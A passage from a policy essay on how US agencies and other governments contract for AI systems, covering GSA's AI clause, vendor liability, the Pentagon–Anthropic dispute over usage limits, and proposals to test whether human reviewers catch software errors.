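| Accuracy | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy | No maximum error rate |
| Changes that make the model worse | Notice within seven days | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
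| Replacement of a model | Reasonable efforts to offer 30 days' access to a major new version, or 15 days' to a minor one, alongside the old model | Access isn't guaranteed |
| Government tests | Best efforts to supply tools for testing the system as the agency has set it up | The tests cover the software, not the people who review its output |
| Removal after the government ends the contract for cause | The cost of taking the system out | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

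A contractor that promises "reasonable efforts" doesn't guarantee how well the product will perform. An agency that wants an enforceable performance figure, like ShotSpotter's 90% guarantee, has to add one to the contract. The contractor must also make the model indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which would help a caseworker more than a confident wrong answer.

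The notice rule covers changes that materially worsen performance or truthfulness, increase bias or weaken safeguards. The contractor has to explain the change, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found. Suppose a benefit agency's software summarises 2,000 files a day, and an update makes it drop details of claimants' disabilities. If the contractor discovers this after 30 days and reports it seven days later, caseworkers will have read 74,000 summaries from the weakened model. A contractor that seldom tests its product may take longer to discover the problem and so report it later.

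The government's right to run its own tests is therefore the most valuable part of the clause. A federal agency can now run its own test cases on the system that its staff use, though the right is of little use to an agency that has no such cases. The agency can also suspend the system at any time. The June draft allowed a suspension to last only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem, but the final version has no such limit. Zava recommends trying out the testing route during a pilot, which is good advice for any buyer, since a demonstration on a separate copy of the model may not show how the agency's own version behaves.

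Agencies may also test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. An executive order from July 2025 requires them to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles", and earlier drafts of GSA's proposed clause relied heavily on that phrase. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who was relieved that most of those references have gone. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that testing for bias is hard to criticise but that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people. Vendors can only guess what a test for ideology would measure, so they cannot prepare for it as they would for a published accuracy test. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the June draft let the government keep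 its benchmarks secret unless it used them to justify action against a contractor over bias.

Secret tests have one good use, which is to stop vendors from tuning their products to questions they know in advance. An agency should keep some of its test cases secret, but it could still publish what it is measuring and the score a product needs.

The clause offers almost nothing to people outside the contract. The 25% cap limits what a contractor owes towards the government's cost of removing a product. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million, even if removal cost $1.5 million. Neither Wiley's alert nor Zava's account lists any payment to people harmed by a wrong output, any promise to cover the agency's losses if those people sue, or any duty to tell them about the error. That fits the clause's title, which is about safeguarding data. If an agency learned on day 37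 that its summaries had been leaving out disabilities, it would still have to decide for itself whether to reopen the claims.

The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking. This could stop a vendor from using its standard terms to forbid testing. It would probably not override an accuracy disclaimer like Clearview's, because the clause doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

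### Who answers for a model the contractor didn't build

Federal agencies often buy AI from a prime contractor, the firm that signs the contract, and that firm may have built its product on another company's model. The clause makes the prime contractor responsible for carrying out its terms. The contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. It must also pass many of the clause's duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, and report a material violation within 72 hours.

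Companies objected to the June draft. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's AI behaves (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued similarly in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control".

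The prime contractor controls more than the objection suggests, though the objection is hard to dispute as a statement about fairness. The contractor chose the model, connected it to the agency's data and decided what the user would see. It can also bargain with the model's maker, with which the agency usually has no contract. If the contractor weren't responsible for the finished product, the agency would usually have to pursue a supplier that had no contractual duty to it.

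GSA accepted part of the criticism. If another company decides to retire a model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement. GSA also limited which subcontractors the duties apply to. Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", since a company that publishes an open model may never see any government data. That principle works well for leaks but less well for mistakes, because a model may cause software to misread an agency's files even if its maker never handles them.

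Contractors' groups wanted further changes. The Professional Services Council welcomed several changes in the June draft but asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens (PSC, 2026). The Alliance for Digital Innovation told Will that parts of the final clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Both groups represent firms that would bear the costs, so their warnings should be discounted somewhat. Still, a small vendor that has to prepare documents, trace subcontractors and support government testing for one modest order may decide not to bid, and the agency could end up choosing among a few large companies.

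### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Most of the vendors described so far want to leave decisions about use to the customer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond those in the law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Vendors rarely tell customers this, and the claim is about accuracy as much as ethics. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in that use but that a private company should not dictate terms for military operations. Its position has some democratic force, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. But a product can still be too unreliable for a lawful use.

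The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which, according to Goodwin and Salem, barred Pentagon contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

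The court cases were about what the government may do to a vendor and did not address who must pay when Claude makes a mistake. But the appeals ruling affects the safeguards that vendors will offer, because a vendor that limits military use, as Amazon limited police use of its face matching, now risks losing its other defence customers. Such a vendor may find it safer to sell without limits and write in the manual that the customer is responsible for lawful use.

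If the government insists on deciding every lawful use, the officials who approve a use should answer for that choice and shouldn't be able to blame the vendor later for not stopping them. The vendor would still be responsible for describing truthfully what its model can do. Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons would be strong evidence against an official who ignored it.

GSA had taken the Pentagon's side of this argument in its first draft, which it released just after the government broke with Anthropic, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", which GSA had removed by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also dropped a rule that would have stopped a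 system from refusing requests because of its vendor's policies, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Civilian agencies that buy through GSA can therefore probably still accept a vendor's limits on use.

Goodwin and Salem see a wider problem with settling such questions by contract. An agency must normally publish a draft regulation and consider the public's comments, but when it buys software, a few officials and a company can decide what the software may do without having to tell anyone else. They propose that Congress write limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance into purchasing law, which it used in 2018 to restrict purchases from certain Chinese technology companies. The limits would then bind the Pentagon whichever vendor it chose, and would no longer depend on one company's willingness to lose a customer.

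### Canada, the European Union and American cities

Other governments have written down in advance what a buyer should ask for, and they divide the work differently.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal departments. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as systems that replace it, so calling a product "decision support" doesn't exempt it. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that places it at one of four levels of impact, and publishes the result. The requirements rise with the level, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The directive places no direct duties on the vendor, but a department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders audit it.

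The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in 2025, place most of the work on the vendor. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version turns many of the AI Act's duties into contractual promises, including duties on data quality, logging, accuracy and human oversight. An agency can therefore demand them now, although the Act's own high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. The vendor must also help the agency explain individual decisions and submit to audits. The clauses are voluntary, and they leave liability to the rest of the contract, where a vendor can still cap it at a low amount.

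The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, offers templates for buyers with few specialists. Vendors use its fact sheet to describe a system's purpose, training and test data, performance figures, known biases, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. Its vendor agreement provides contract terms to accompany the fact sheet. Nashville's school district, for example, could have learned from a completed fact sheet how close a gun must be to a camera to be detected.

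| Instrument | What it asks of the vendor | What it asks of the agency and its operators | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Access for testing and audit, through the contract | Published impact assessment, testing, trained staff, and a human decision at high impact | How well the human catches errors |
| EU model clauses | Documentation, logs, stated accuracy, a design that allows oversight, and help with explanations | Use within the agreed purpose and instructions | Liability, and whether oversight works in practice |
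| GovAI templates | A fact sheet on data, performance and weak points, plus contract promises | Reading the answers and deciding whether they are good enough | Who checks the vendor's figures |

Canada's approach works better when the danger lies in how an agency uses a product, because a vendor can't assess a benefit office's staffing or appeals process. The European clauses are better at getting information that only the vendor has. The fact sheet takes the fewest resources of the three and would suit a town with one IT manager, but a vendor fills it in. ShotSpotter could enter 97% accuracy, which is true by its own method, but a buyer who didn't know how the company counts errors would learn little from the figure.

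The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. Requiring them at renewal would cover AI features added to software an agency already has. The federation also recommends sorting purchases by risk, as San José and Colorado do, so that a tool that flags families for investigation gets more scrutiny than one that schedules meetings.

### Evidence and public approval before adoption

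Green, who surveyed the 41 oversight policies, proposes a stricter two-stage test. First, the agency must show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and that the planned human oversight will work, with evidence from experiments or comparable use. Then the public or its representatives must review and approve that case before the agency may adopt the tool. The agency would have to justify the tool before buying it, whereas now critics usually have to argue against one already installed.

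The most original part of Green's proposal is its call for evidence of how many of the system's errors the human reviewer catches. None of the instruments above requires this evidence. They cover whether a human will review the output, whether that person has training, or whether the screen lets them reject it.

Testing whether staff catch the software's errors need not cost much. Suppose a welfare agency gives its caseworkers 1,000 old files to review with the new software's scores attached, and the agency knows that 100 of the scores are wrong. At five minutes a file, the review takes about 83 hours, or roughly $4,200 of staff time at $50 an hour. If the caseworkers catch 80 of the 100 errors, the agency can be fairly confident that their true catch rate is between about 72% and 88%. It also learns how often they overrule a correct score. The federation put the median value of the state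 AI contracts in one collection at about $1 million. Even if designing the exercise and checking the old files raised the cost tenfold, it would be around 4% of the value of such a contract.

Testing is relatively more expensive for small buyers. North Port's first-year subscription to Clearview costs $11,400, so even a minimal test would add more than a third to the price. Small agencies could share one test, though the result would be less reliable for an office whose staff have less time or worse records than the office that ran it. An agency would also need to repeat the test after a major update, and many have no one free to do it. The Agriculture Department official who called human review "untenable" for lack of staff would presumably object to testing the reviewers for the same reason. But an agency without 83 hours to find out whether its reviewers catch errors probably doesn't have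 time for proper reviews either.

Public approval is more burdensome, mainly because it causes delay. Several American cities already require council approval before police use surveillance technology. San Diego's ordinance covered hundreds of tools that the city already had, and the council loosened it in 2024. Approval can also be a poor check on a vendor's claims if, as with Portland's volunteers, the people consulted get much of their information from the vendor. The public should therefore vote after seeing independent evidence rather than a sales presentation, which is why Green's order of events matters.

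Vendors could object that a long approval process keeps useful tools from people who need them and favours large companies that can afford to wait. That objection is reasonable for a program that sorts an agency's post. It is weaker for software that can stop a family's rent money or send armed police to a school, where agencies often keep a system for years after buying it. A sensible compromise would require the full process only for decisions as serious as these, and let an agency first run a short pilot in which nobody acts on the output. The pilot would supply much of the evidence that Green wants, and the vendor would have a strong reason to help collect it because it couldn't make the sale without it.
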